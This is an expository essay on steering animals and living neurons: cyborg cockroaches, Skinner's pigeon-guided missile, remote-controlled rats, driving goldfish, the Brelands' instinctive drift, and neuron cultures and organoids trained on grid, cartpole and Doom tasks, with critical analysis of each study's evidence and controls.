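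Animals usually habituate more slowly to strong stimuli than to mild ones such as a light tap, so their responses to electrical pulses may decline at a different rate. In *Toward generic control for soft robotic systems*, Sun, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured habituation in a steering task and tried to reduce it by stimulating less often. The cockroach had to walk to a target without straying more than 5 centimetres from a straight line.

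Their program uses a neural network, trained on recordings, to predict roughly where each of several possible commands would take the insect. A safety rule then checks the predictions. It relies on a *control barrier function*, h, which is zero or positive wherever the insect is allowed to be. For this corridor, a simple choice would be

h = 0.05 − |Y|

where Y is the distance from the centre line in metres. At Y = 0.01, h is 0.04 and the cockroach can wander as it likes. At Y = 0.045, h is only 0.005, and a step outwards would make it negative, so the program intervenes. For comparison, Sun and colleagues used a program that kept stimulating whenever the insect faced the wrong way, even in the middle of the corridor.

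Over eight trials, the sparing program kept most paths inside the corridor, while paths under the comparison program often left it. The cockroaches habituated under both programs. The share of the path inside the corridor fell quickly as pulses added up under the comparison program, but stayed high under the sparing program even after more than 120 pulses. Sun and colleagues do not report how many cockroaches they tested.

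They attribute the difference mainly to habituation, but the number of pulses can't be the whole explanation, because the two programs performed differently after the same number. The longer rests between pulses may have helped, since animals habituate more slowly when a stimulus comes less often. Unlike the other program, the sparing one also predicts the insect's movement, so better-chosen commands could explain some of its advantage. A fairer test would use one program and vary only how often it is allowed to stimulate.

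Insects might habituate less to light than to electrical stimulation. The University of Osaka reports consistent responses to ultraviolet over 150 trials, whereas responses to electrical stimulation declined. The helmet works through an undamaged eye and stays off while the insect is walking, so it is unclear whether the insects habituate less to light itself or the team used it more sparingly. *Paraborg*, a 2026 project on cockroaches that deliver drugs, instead built countermeasures to habituation into its manual controls, including a "U-turn counter" for an antenna that has stopped responding.

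Stimulation can also leave a lasting preference. In *Cercus electric stimulation enables cockroach with trajectory*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) steered cockroaches in a T-shaped maze by stimulating one cercus. After five consecutive sessions, the insects preferred one arm of the maze. Varnon, however, found no sign that hissing cockroaches learned to associate a scent with being lifted by hand. If steering does train the insect, a cockroach that has received many left-turn commands may later go left without one, and a program tuned on its earlier behaviour would become less accurate.

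### Leaving the footwork to the insect

All of these programs leave the individual steps to the cockroach. *Burst Stimulation for Sustained Locomotion Control and Autonomous Navigation* describes a similar arrangement in beetles, in which the program sets the general course and the beetle's nervous system handles sensing and leg movements.

This saves much engineering. The program that got cockroaches over low obstacles in 48 of 49 runs contained no instructions for climbing. Using an insect also saves energy. According to Tran-Ngoc and colleagues, small walking robots use 10 to 1,000 milliwatts to move, while stimulating an insect takes a few hundred microwatts. Their whole backpack, including a heat-sensitive camera and a computer to interpret its images, used 205.5 milliwatts and could run for about 2.2 hours on a small battery.

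The designer gives up control of the route, so a cockroach at a low obstacle may climb over it or walk along it first. This hardly matters if the insect only has to reach a destination, but it would matter a lot if it had to stay off a fragile surface or search every corner. The insect's habits can also work against the program. In the four runs in which the cockroach kept backing away from a wall, the program repeatedly steered it toward the wall again.

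A program can also do harm by interfering at the wrong moment. University of Osaka's *AI-powered terrain recognition helps cyborg cockroaches navigate faster* (2026) explains that older systems steered cockroaches around obstacles they could have climbed. The team first wrote a program that allowed climbing, but it could not recognise the terrain and kept sending steering commands while the cockroach climbed, which made it hesitate. They then added real-time terrain recognition so that the program could avoid interfering with the climb.

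University of Osaka's *AI listens to insect body signals to guide cyborg cockroaches* (2026) describes monitoring the insect's internal physiological signals as well as its movement. Movement alone is crude evidence of an animal's condition, because a stationary cockroach might be resting, blocked or alarmed, and the same pulse may not suit all three.

The equipment can impair the abilities that make an insect useful to the designer. In the study of the implanted controller, intact cockroaches took an average of 9.6 seconds to get through a gap, while those wearing a backpack took 20.6 seconds. Cockroaches with the electronics inside their bodies took 8.1 seconds, which was not significantly different from the time for intact insects. Evidence about how well a wild cockroach squeezes through rubble therefore may not apply to one that carries a camera and a battery.

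### Demonstrations and field use

Tran-Ngoc and colleagues also sent a cockroach through a mock disaster site with broken cement. It visited all its targets in the set order, though the program had to rouse it nine times. The camera system correctly identified people 11 times and ignored three hot objects. This was a demonstration, with two people to find and targets the researchers had chosen beforehand. The team lists accurate on-board positioning among the improvements still to come, and a program that steers by the direction of a target needs the insect's position to work.

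They did measure the camera system separately, and it told people from other subjects with 87 per cent accuracy. As with the moth used as a scent sensor, most reports would be false if targets were rare. If the system is equally accurate for people and other subjects, and one warm object in a hundred is a person, only about 6 per cent of its reports of a person would be correct (0.0087 / (0.0087 + 0.1287)). Repeated images from different angles could improve its accuracy, but rescuers would still need to check before digging.

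Lin and colleagues released four cockroaches on a 2-by-2-metre outdoor plot. Together the insects crossed 80.25 per cent of its grid squares in 10 minutes and 31 seconds, while individually they covered between 14 and 45.75 per cent. But the program gave random commands every ten seconds, and the researchers had roused the insects with a chemical beforehand. There was no comparison group of roused but unsteered cockroaches, so it is unclear how much the electrodes added. *Natural-artificial hybrid swarm* (2024) reports a harder task, in which a program guided a group across unfamiliar sand with hills and obstacles while allowing for differences in how individual insects responded.

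In *Paraborg*, one cockroach carried a camera past three checkpoints to a target. A human operator used its pictures to guide a second insect, which carried an injector, and then fired the injector into a piece of silicone. In May 2026 the University of Osaka was still saying that cyborg insects "may one day" support disaster search.

Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency, whose staff had advised Tran-Ngoc and colleagues, had already sent ten cyborg cockroaches to Myanmar with the national rescue team after the March 2025 earthquake. The insects found no survivors in the first days of searching. We can't calculate a success rate from this, because nobody knows whether anyone was alive within their reach. The German company Swarm Biotactics has also been developing cockroaches that carry cameras for military reconnaissance. In military use, an opponent who knew which cue steered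 the insects could try to supply it too.

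## Training animals as operators, and the return of instinct

A designer who steers an insect with light or electrodes can use only the responses the insect already has. A trainer can get around this limit with *operant* or *instrumental conditioning*, which means giving an animal food, or something else it wants, whenever it performs a chosen action, so that it performs that action more often. The drive is still hunger, but the trainer decides what the animal must do to satisfy it. Pigeons, for example, will aim at ships in return for grain, although they did not evolve to do so.

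The trainer still has to be careful about what earns the food. In *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960), the psychologist B. F. Skinner retells a First World War story in which British submarines released food in the English Channel so that gulls would learn to follow submarines and reveal German ones. The gulls followed British submarines too, because their training had given them no reason to tell the two apart.

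### Pigeons that steered by pecking

Skinner began testing pigeons as missile guides in 1940. In the first version, a harnessed pigeon moved its head towards a bull's-eye, and motors moved the bird in the same direction. This worked across a room, but a distant target shifts very little in the bird's view, so the pigeons started steering dangerously late, and their natural way of pursuing things did not suit a missile. Skinner's group, supported by the food company General Mills, therefore switched from head movements to pecking.

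A lens in the missile's nose projected an image of the ground onto a translucent plate, and the pigeon pecked at the target in the image. Four air valves rested against the edges of the plate, and each peck briefly jarred them open. The left and right valves let air into opposite sides of a flexible diaphragm, and the top and bottom valves did the same for a second one. A peck in the centre let in equal amounts of air, so the diaphragms stayed neutral. If the image moved even a quarter of an inch off-centre, the pecks moved with it, more air entered on one side, and the diaphragm sent a correction to the steering.

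In the notation y = d(b(e(x))), e is the lens and plate, b is the pigeon, and d is the valves. Training changes b, much as adding a receptor gene did in the silkmoth.

The pigeons received a few grains after a varying number of pecks, which kept them pecking for minutes at a time without a reward. They learned to ignore patches that represented clouds or anti-aircraft fire, and to stay on one target while another was in view. One pigeon held a street intersection on an aerial map for five minutes, although a pause of a second or two would have lost it. The birds also got used to loud noise and other distractions. This same fading of responses makes cockroaches harder to steer, but it was useful here because it affected the distractions and not the task.

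To guard against lapses, the engineers put three pigeons in the nose and combined their signals. If each bird independently made a mistake a tenth of the time, at least two would be wrong at once 2.8 per cent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). This protection is weaker when the birds make mistakes for the same reason. When two ships were in view, the birds might also choose different ones. Skinner's group found that the bird in the minority would switch to the other ship if punished.

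The US Office of Scientific Research and Development funded the work in June 1943. By December, three pigeons could steer a simulator that tilted and turned like the missile while it followed a target around a room. In January 1944, the office refused to extend the contract, and a final hearing before a committee of scientists went badly. One committee member had calculated from the pigeons' signal that the missile would swing wildly and lose its target. The simulator had not done this, and another scientist at the hearing had seen it track well. Skinner thought the calculation had gone wrong because pecks near the edge of the plate landed at an angle, so the signal was not proportional to the error.

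Skinner also brought a live pigeon, which had spent 35 hours in its harness. When the committee opened the pigeon's box, light flooded the screen and almost hid the target, but the bird kept pecking accurately. Skinner thought this only reminded the scientists how far-fetched the proposal was. The official reason for rejecting it was that it would delay projects with more immediate promise.

Skinner was defending his own idea. He gives no hit rates, and the tests he describes used simulators rather than missiles in flight. After the war, the Naval Research Laboratory studied the idea again under the name ORCON, for "organic control". Its pigeons steered towards a ship in a film showing the view from an aircraft approaching at 600 miles per hour. Skinner reports that they tracked the ship surprisingly well, though a single bird occasionally lost it. Pigeons left over from the wartime project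 were tested after six years without practice, and they immediately pecked at their old target correctly.

### Rats with a reward in the brain

Food is awkward to deliver to an animal crawling through rubble. In *Rat navigation guided by remote control*, Talwar, Xu and Hawley (2002) delivered both the cue and the reward by stimulating the rat's brain.

Science News' *Rescue Rat* describes how researchers trained five rats fitted with implanted electrodes and backpacks of electronics. As a rat approached a turning point in a maze, the operator stimulated the brain region that receives signals from the whiskers on one side, imitating a touch there. If the rat turned that way, the operator stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a group of nerve fibres involved in reward. This reward stimulation also kept the rats moving forward. Genome Biology (2002) reports that the operator could be up to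 500 metres away and could guide the rats through pipes and mazes.

The rats continued to follow the cues when the researchers moved them from a tight figure-eight course to an open space. According to Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control*, the operators also steered them through piles of broken concrete and into brightly lit, open areas, which rats instinctively avoid. Reward can outweigh an evolved avoidance, at least while the operator keeps supplying it, but does not remove it. In *Here come the Ratbots*, Clarke quotes Talwar as saying that the rats are not zombies and "work with their instincts".

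This arrangement lets an operator choose almost any route. The rat has learned to obey turn signals but does not know the destination, so the operator has to signal each turn.

### Goldfish that drive

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel trained goldfish to drive a vehicle to a target. They put each fish in a water tank on wheels, with a camera that tracked its position. When the fish swam near a wall of the tank and faced outwards, the vehicle drove in that direction. The fish received food when the vehicle reached a pink board on the wall of the room.

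Science News reports that six fish trained for about a dozen half-hour sessions. They averaged about 2.5 successful trips in their first session and 17.5 in their last. They also reached the pink board from random starting positions, so they were not repeating a memorised series of movements. They did not mistake boards of other colours for the target, and they found the pink board after the researchers moved it to the other side of the room.

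The coloured boards are a useful test because they show what the fish ignore as well as what they approach. But every pink board was a correct target, so the tests don't show whether the fish could learn to tell it from a second pink board that never brought food. Shachar Givon, one of the researchers, told GPB that the study hints that navigational ability is universal rather than specific to an environment. The study does show that goldfish can navigate on land, but a test of one species in a small room is limited evidence that the ability is universal.

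Liu, Givon and colleagues (2025), in *Whole Body Motor Adaptation in Goldfish Using Fish Operated Vehicle*, changed the steering so that the vehicle moved 45 degrees to the right of where the fish faced. Eight of the twelve fish that started training qualified for this test; three had died, and one never drove well enough. Over 15 sessions of six trips each, the estimated number of successful trips rose from 1.9 to 3.4 per session, about what the fish had achieved with normal steering. The average error in direction fell from 11.4 degrees to almost zero.

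When the researchers restored the normal steering, the fish tended to err in the opposite direction by about 6 degrees, though the uncertainty range includes zero. Liu and colleagues take this after-effect as a sign that the fish had formed an internal model of the altered steering. If so, the fish coped by learning about the vehicle, which took several sessions, whereas the silkmoth with a faulty motor corrected its course at once by reacting to what it smelled and saw.

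A 90-degree rotation was much harder. Three fish took part, and their successful trips rose from almost none to only 1.3 out of six.

### The raccoon's coins and the pig's bank

The psychologists Keller and Marian Breland worked on Skinner's pigeon project and later ran Animal Behavior Enterprises, a company that trained animals for shows, shop displays and television commercials. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reports that they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. They considered the business a success, but the same kind of failure kept recurring.

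The Brelands planned a display in which a raccoon would put coins in a metal box for food. The raccoon quickly learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go of it. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and held it for several seconds before dropping it. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon rubbed them together and dipped them into the box without releasing them, sometimes for minutes. The rubbing got worse even though it brought no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

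Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", usually four or five for one reward. At first they did this quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along with its snout, tossing them in the air and dropping them again. Eventually a pig would take about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food for the day. When the Brelands made the pigs hungrier, the behaviour became stronger.

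The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*, in which trained behaviour gradually shifts towards the species' innate behaviour, usually its way of getting food. Raccoons rub and wash their food, which may help remove a crayfish's shell, and pigs root for food.

Drift is hard to explain by reward alone, because reward should make behaviour that brings food more common and behaviour that delays it less common. The pigs already knew a quick way to earn food, but they abandoned it for one that took more effort and brought less food. Lack of appetite can't explain this either, since hunger made the drift worse.

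Some of the Brelands' examples are easier to explain by reward than others. They wanted one group of chickens to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half began scratching at it vigorously. The scratching did not delay the food, so the chickens could have learned it by accident when food happened to arrive as they scratched. The Brelands accepted this possibility, and turned the behaviour into a "dancing chicken" exhibit.

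### How a coin comes to be treated as food

Later researchers attributed drift to *Pavlovian conditioning*, in which an animal learns that one thing predicts another, whatever the animal does. If a light comes on just before food arrives, pigeons begin to peck the light, even though they would get the food anyway. Psychologists call this *autoshaping*. A raccoon that gets food after handling coins could learn that coins predict food and start treating them as food.

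*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) describes a 1969 experiment in which the two kinds of learning conflicted. Pigeons received food after a light came on, but only if they did not peck the light. They pecked less than in ordinary autoshaping but did not stop, so they lost food they could have had by not pecking.

Dayan and colleagues modelled this as a competition between what reward has taught the pigeon and an automatic pull towards pecking. The probability p that the pigeon correctly holds back is

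p = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(q_N − q_G) − ωv])

Here q_N and q_G are the values the pigeon has learned for not pecking and for pecking, and v is the amount of food it expects on a trial. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the automatic pull, and μ sets how sharply the pigeon favours the stronger option. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the result into a probability.

After enough practice, q_N is 1 and q_G is 0. The expected food v equals p, because the pigeon eats on exactly those trials on which it holds back. The equation becomes

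p = σ(μ[1 − ω − ωp])

With μ = 5, a pigeon with a weak pull (ω = 0.2) holds back on about 95 per cent of trials, while one with a strong pull (ω = 0.8) holds back on only about 38 per cent. More reward training would not help the second pigeon, because it has already learned the values of both actions correctly.

The model also suggests why hunger made the pigs worse, though Dayan and colleagues did not simulate this. In the model, hunger amplifies whichever tendency is already stronger. If hunger doubles the value of food, and so doubles q_N and v, the pigeon with the weak pull holds back on nearly every trial, but the one with the strong pull does so on only about 34 per cent.

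The equation does not explain why the pigs took weeks to go wrong, because the pigeon in the model learns all three quantities at the same rate. Dayan and colleagues suggest that a newly trained animal considers the consequences of its actions, including the delay to its food. With practice the task becomes a habit that no longer involves thinking ahead, and the automatic pull may disrupt it more easily. They propose testing this by damaging the brain areas that support either kind of control.

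The form of the behaviour depends on the object that signals food, as well as on the prediction of food. *William Timberlake*, Arnet's biography of the psychologist, describes a 1975 experiment in which the signal was a live rat on a platform. The other rats sniffed and explored it, as rats do with one another around food, rather than biting it as they should have if they simply treated the signal as food. In a study published in 1982, Timberlake and two students used a rolling ball bearing as the signal, and rats chased it like prey and chewed it. Timberlake concluded that a signal brings out whichever parts of the animal's natural feeding behaviour suit the object.

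In another experiment, from 1978, rats carried ball bearings in exchange for food or water. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *A study of misbehavior*, the rats delivered the balls more slowly for food than for water, and nylon balls more slowly than metal ones. Clumsiness or tiredness should have slowed them equally for either reward. They may have been slower with nylon because it is nicer to chew.

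These experiments matter because the Brelands' own evidence is mostly anecdotal. They chose their examples from their failures, ran no controlled comparisons, and gave no overall rate of drift among the 6,000 animals. The few rates they gave differ widely. More than half of the chickens on the platform scratched at it, but only about 20 per cent of those that had to peck toy capsules off a slide dragged the capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor. Arnet notes that there was little rigorous data before Timberlake's group and a few others studied drift in the laboratory. The evidence establishes that drift occurs, but not how often a designer should expect it.

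### When the trained objective holds

Training seems much more likely to last when the rewarded action is also what the animal would naturally do with food or a signal for food.

| Animal and object | Action that earns food | Natural action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon, image of a target | peck it | peck it | pecks for minutes without grain |
| Goldfish, pink board | approach it | approach it | more trips and straighter routes |
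| Pigeon, light that signals food | leave it alone | peck it | keeps pecking and loses food |
| Raccoon, coins | let go of them | rub and wash them | rubs them more and more |
| Pig, wooden coins | carry them to the bank | root them about | slows down over weeks |

Dayan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which chicks had to run away from food to get it, and could not learn to do so.

Skinner's pigeons are therefore weaker evidence for the power of reward than they appear. A pigeon that associates an image with grain will tend to peck it even without a reward for pecking, so instinct probably helped keep the missile on target. The goldfish had a similar advantage with normal steering. When the steering was rotated by 90 degrees, they had to face well away from the board to drive towards it, and a natural tendency to swim towards the board may partly explain why they did so badly. Three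 fish are too few to separate this effect from the general difficulty of the task.

Talwar's rats had no coin to chew and received no food, so they had less opportunity for this kind of drift. But the pigs also worked well at first, and a demonstration lasting a few days would not have revealed their problem. A designer who plans to use an animal for months therefore needs to test it for that long.

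Designers can reduce the risk by choosing an action that resembles how the animal feeds, or an object unlike its food. They can also use a barrier, but this may hide the drive without weakening it. The Brelands trained chickens to pull a loop that swung a miniature bat, while a cage kept the birds away from the ball. The chickens performed well until the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs. The birds then jumped onto the playing field and chased the ball, pecking it in every direction, although they had never been able to reach it before or been fed for chasing it.

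## Giving cultured neurons a task

A trainer can reward a hungry pigeon with grain. Neurons in a dish get nutrients from the fluid around them whatever they do, so a designer can usually teach them a task only with electrical pulses. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* traces the approach to Potter and colleagues, who connected cultures to a simulated animal. DeMarse and colleagues later had cultures control the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft.

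When a machine that uses cultured neurons gets better at its task, the cells may have changed, but the software that sends signals to them and reads their activity may also have changed. Unless the experimenters separate the two effects, nobody can tell how much the neurons contribute to controlling the machine.

### Growing a culture on a chip

Researchers can grow the neurons from a little blood or skin instead of taking them from a brain. They turn some of the cells into stem cells and then into neurons, as Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, explains in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*.

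Zhou and colleagues grew neurons of the kinds found in the cortex and hippocampus for the grid study, which Cortical Labs ran with the Honda Research Institute Europe. They froze the cells after 30 or 40 days and thawed a batch whenever they needed a new culture. They placed each culture on a chip with 60 electrodes and a coating that helps neurons stick. Some cultures also had a layer of astrocytes, cells that support neurons in the brain. The team then waited 60 days before testing and replaced half the fluid three times a week.

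During those weeks, the neurons form connections that the designer did not plan. A culture of 200,000 neurons has more than 3,000 per electrode, so the designer can stimulate and observe the network only coarsely.

### From odour to pulses, and from spikes to moves

The simulated agent in the study moves on a grid of 6 by 6 squares with barriers around the edge. Food appears on a random square and gives off an odour. At each step the agent's sensor has one of three values: −1 if the odour is strongest to the left, 0 if it is strongest ahead, and 1 if it is strongest to the right or behind. The agent can turn left, move forward or turn right. The culture has to link each sensor value to the matching move, which a programmer could do in three lines of code.

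The encoder turns the sensor value x into a pulse frequency F:

F(x) = F_min + (F_max − F_min) · (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

If F_min is 4 pulses per second and F_max is 40, food to the left produces 4 pulses per second, food ahead produces 22, and food to the right or behind produces 40. In the second stage of the study, a group of electrodes in the middle of the chip delivered these pulses simultaneously, so the direction of the food was encoded only in the pulses' frequency, not in their position on the chip.

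The decoder counts spikes in three other regions, one for each move, all equally far from the middle. Some regions are busier than others even without stimulation, so the decoder compares each count with that region's spontaneous activity before the episode. If the forward region's count rises from its usual 50 spikes to 60, while the left region's rises from its usual 10 to 15, the agent turns left, because the left count has risen by half and the forward count by only a fifth.

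Only the cells can form a link between a frequency and the right move, because the encoder and decoder contain no such link and stay fixed during a trial.

*Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* describes other ways to read the spikes. In some robots, wheel speed rises with the neurons' firing rate, and one robot arm follows the *centre of activity*, the average position of the neurons that are firing.

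### Feedback, and how the cells change

After each move, the software calculates a reward. Reaching the food adds 2 points, hitting a barrier subtracts 0.2, and any other move adds the relative change in odour strength. The odour weakens exponentially with distance from the food.

If the reward is positive, the culture receives five 80-millisecond bursts of regular pulses, at 100 pulses per second. If the reward is zero or negative, each electrode has a one-in-three chance of being active, and the active ones deliver pulses at irregular intervals. Both kinds of feedback go to the middle region and the three action regions. They last twice as long as the odour stimulation, so feedback takes up about two thirds of each step.

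Feedback can affect later moves because activity changes the connections between neurons. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* describes experiments in which paired pulses at 10 per second strengthened some connections in cortical cultures, weakened others, and remodelled much of the network. Zhou and colleagues write this as

θ_next = g(r(score), θ)

where θ stands for everything about the cells that affects how they respond, r is the rule that turns the score into pulses, and g is the way the cells change. The designer writes r but not g.

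Ordered bursts are meant to preserve the connections that led to a good move, and random pulses are meant to break up those that led to a bad one. But other things besides feedback also influence the cells.

By the study's formulas, a turn brings zero reward, because the agent stays on the same square and the odour stays equally strong. Even a correct turn is therefore followed by random pulses, as a mistake is, and only a forward move can bring the ordered bursts. The results fit this, because the cultures improved mainly in the timing of their forward moves.

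Three other recent projects gave the parts of the system different roles:

| Task | Encoder | Feedback to the cells | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding food on a grid | fixed during a trial | ordered or random pulses after every move | fixed during a trial |
| Balancing a pole | fixed once chosen | pulses after attempts, when performance drops | fixed once chosen |
| Playing *Doom* | learns | ordered or random pulses | learns |
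| Recognising Braille | fixed | none | learns |

### Searching through 1,296 settings

Zhou and colleagues did not know which pulses would work, so they varied six settings: the lowest and highest frequency, the strength and width of each pulse, and two that controlled the pace of the game. Four options for each frequency and three for each of the other settings gave 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations.

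In the first stage, 16 cultures played single episodes of 30 steps. A central program sent the same setting to several cultures and averaged their scores. The team used the results to shortlist 64 settings and tried these on ten other cultures, four times each. Five of these cultures played 150 steps without a break, and the other five played five episodes of 30 steps with two-minute rests. The twelve successful settings consistently beat the baselines, which were simulated random spikes and replayed recordings of spontaneous activity. All twelve used the strongest pulses available, and none used the highest frequency.

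Under the best settings, the cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the deep Q-network over 150 unbroken steps and 1.25 times as much over five episodes. They scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as much as the replayed recordings.

The deep Q-network was a modest baseline, with a single hidden layer of eight units. It learned from each experience only once, whereas such programs normally store experiences and learn from them repeatedly. Given up to 1,000 episodes, it reached about 75 per cent of the maximum score. The ratios of 1.18 and 1.25 therefore measure how quickly each system improves at the start, when both still play badly, a comparison Zhou and colleagues chose deliberately.

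The cultures did better with rests than without over the same number of steps, and the gains appeared only from the third episode. This might reflect a slower kind of adaptation. But the rest between trials with different settings was also two minutes, so the effects of one setting may have carried over into the next.

### What the controls establish

In one control, the team ran the game on chips that held fluid but no cells. The moves matched the odour signal only 7 to 10 per cent of the time, with almost no trend. The electronics alone therefore can't solve the task.

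A chip without cells did much worse than the 33 per cent expected by chance. That figure assumes a controller that picks its moves at random, whereas one that keeps repeating the same move can get stuck in a position where that move is always wrong. A score below chance is therefore not in itself a sign that living cells are doing anything.

The other control used recordings of the best runs. The team matched the three regions to the three moves in each of the five wrong ways and recalculated how often the moves would have been correct. On average, the share of correct moves started at 32 per cent and ended at 29 per cent, whereas with the correct assignment it had risen from 39 to 53 per cent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that performance depended on the correct assignment.

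This average could not have come out any other way. At each step, one region wins and one move is correct. Of the six possible assignments, exactly two give the winning region the correct move, so the six agreement rates must add up to 2. If the true assignment has a rate of p, the average of the other five is

(2 − p) / 5

For the fifth episode's rate, p = 0.528, this gives 0.294, as in the study. Whenever agreement under the true assignment rises, the average agreement under the wrong assignments must fall.

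Swapping the left and right assignments while leaving forward in place preserved about two thirds of the upward trend. This is further evidence that the cultures had mostly learned when to move forward.

None of the controls gave living cells the same task with the feedback removed, or with feedback unrelated to the score. The study is good evidence that the cells changed in a useful direction under some settings, but weak evidence that the feedback caused the change. A stronger test would reassign the regions while a culture is playing and let the feedback follow the new assignment, much as the Tokyo researchers crossed the moth robot's cables. If the culture learned the new assignment, the feedback would clearly be directing the change.

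### The worst settings and the best ones

Under the worst one per cent of settings, the moves matched the odour signal 21 per cent of the time in the first episode and 16 per cent in the fifth. The chips without cells showed no decline, and the difference between the two trends is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0055). Zhou and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the cells did adapt, but in a way that was not aligned with the task.

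This may be the most important result in the study for a designer, because someone who knew only the rule for rewarding moves could not have predicted whether a culture would get better or worse. That rule was the same under the best and worst settings. The frequency, strength and timing of the pulses differed, and some of these differences affected the feedback pulses as well as the odour signal.

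The results from the best settings need careful reading too, because the best of many attempts looks good even when nothing has been learned. A controller that picks among the three moves at random would be right about 50 times in 150 steps, but the best of 1,296 such controllers would typically be right about 69 times, or 46 per cent of the time. Averaging over several cultures makes such lucky results less extreme but does not remove them.

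The reported gains shrink as more of the top trials are included. Agreement in the fifth episode was 53 per cent for the top one per cent of trials, 44 per cent for the top five per cent and 42 per cent for the top ten per cent. The second stage had only 256 trials, so its top one per cent is just two or three trials.

Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The team ranked the settings by score, and lucky picks should raise the early episodes as much as the late ones, but agreement rose towards the end in all three groups. The shortlisted settings also came from one set of cultures and worked in another. The team tuned the deep Q-network over thousands of settings and compared the same top percentages, so selection raised the scores of both the cultures and the network. Still, the twelve winning settings came from the same second stage that supplied the reported scores. Running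 only those twelve on new cultures would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Organoids that balance a pole

Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues compared different kinds of feedback in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*. They gave mouse brain organoids the *cartpole* problem, in which a controller pushes a virtual cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. An attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 16 degrees. Small errors grow quickly, so the controller has to keep correcting them.

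The team first recorded each organoid's spontaneous activity to locate individual neurons. They then stimulated each neuron 50 times and noted which others fired in response. Using these results, they chose by hand two input neurons to receive the angle of the pole, two output neurons whose firing would push the cart, and five to twelve others to receive training pulses. They preferred input neurons that directly made the output neurons fire.

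A training session usually lasted 15 minutes, followed by 45 minutes of rest. The organoid received no training pulses while it was balancing the pole. After a failed attempt, the software compared the average time of the last five attempts with that of the last 20. If the recent average was lower, one version sent no training pulses, another sent a brief burst to five neurons in random order, and the adaptive version sent a burst to a pair of neurons chosen by a reinforcement learning program. The program kept an estimate of how much the organoid had improved after earlier pulses to each pair.

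ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* reports that, in the version published in *Cell Reports* in 2026, organoids were "proficient" in 2.3 per cent of sessions without training pulses, 4.4 per cent with random ones and 46 per cent with continuous adaptive training. In the December 2024 preprint, a session counted as proficient if the longest tenth of its attempts to balance the pole lasted at least 20.5 seconds, a threshold based on the best one per cent of results from a controller acting at random.

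The figures of 4.4 and 46 per cent are also not fully comparable, because the 46 per cent comes from experiments that used only adaptive training. When Robbins and colleagues alternated the methods within an experiment, adaptive training produced proficiency in 22.8 per cent of sessions. The preprint reports this as 21 sessions out of 92, compared with 3 out of 68 with random pulses and 3 out of 131 with none. This advantage is smaller, but still much too large to attribute to chance.

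The encoder and decoder did not change during training, so the organoids' responses must have changed. The program that chose the pulses was also learning. In UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), Ash Robbins compares it to an "artificial coach". The program tries different pulses and favours those that tend to be followed by improvement. This method could work on any network that pulses can alter, whether or not the network responds to them as a reward.

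Two findings support this reading. Stimulating the same pair of neurons could improve or worsen performance, depending on the state of the organoid, so the pulses had no fixed value as reward or punishment. Performance also fell back to its starting level after the 45-minute rest.

The choice of neurons also mattered a great deal. If an organoid never kept the pole up for more than 10 seconds in its first session, the researchers picked different input and output neurons. The strength of the direct connections between the chosen neurons accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the best performance across experiments. Some of the skill therefore came from circuits that already existed in the tissue and that the researchers had searched for.

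Robbins and colleagues point out that even a hydrogel, a water-filled material with no cells, appeared to learn Pong in other researchers' work. Improvement in a closed loop is therefore not enough to show that neurons have learned, so the groups that received random pulses or no pulses in the Robbins team's study are valuable.

### Doom, and the software around the cells

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video in which about 200,000 human neurons control the character in *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game. The character wanders through corridors, fires at enemies and often dies. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, built the system by combining the neurons with a standard learning algorithm.

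That algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts a program step by step to increase its expected reward. It trains the encoder, which learns to generate the best stimulation patterns, according to Mintlify's *PPO training*, a page of the project's documentation. The encoder receives information from the game and sets the frequency and strength of the pulses. A decoder then converts spike counts into one of 54 combinations of actions. The software on both sides of the cells can therefore improve by itself, unlike on the grid.

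In *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, Buntz (2026) points to a warning in Cole's own notes that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it can begin to choose the actions itself and make the neurons unnecessary. Cole included test modes so that others could check for this.

Cole, in *doom-neuron*, replies that the run in the video used a very simple decoder, in which each action's score is a weighted sum of the spike counts with nothing added:

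scores = W · v

Here v is the list of spike counts and W is a table of weights. When Cole replaced the spikes with zeros or random numbers, the system did not learn.

These two tests address the worry about the decoder fairly well, because they show that information about the game has to pass through the cells. If v is zero, every score is zero, so the decoder favours no action. Random spikes contain no information about the game, so no set of weights could make use of them.

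Cole's results don't show that the cells learned anything. If one stimulus always produced spikes on the left of the chip and another always produced spikes on the right, the encoder could learn to send the first stimulus whenever the character should turn left. The system would then improve without any change in the cells, and it would still fail with zero or random spikes, as Cole found.

Cole answers this second worry by saying that neurons are not a fixed relay, because the same stimulation produces different spikes at different points in training. Living cells do change in this way, but the change is not necessarily an improvement, and the encoder may just have to keep adjusting to it. Scientific American reports that the combined system did better than the algorithm alone, which suggests that the cells contribute something. To test whether they learn, someone could freeze the encoder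 and decoder halfway through training and see whether the score keeps rising.

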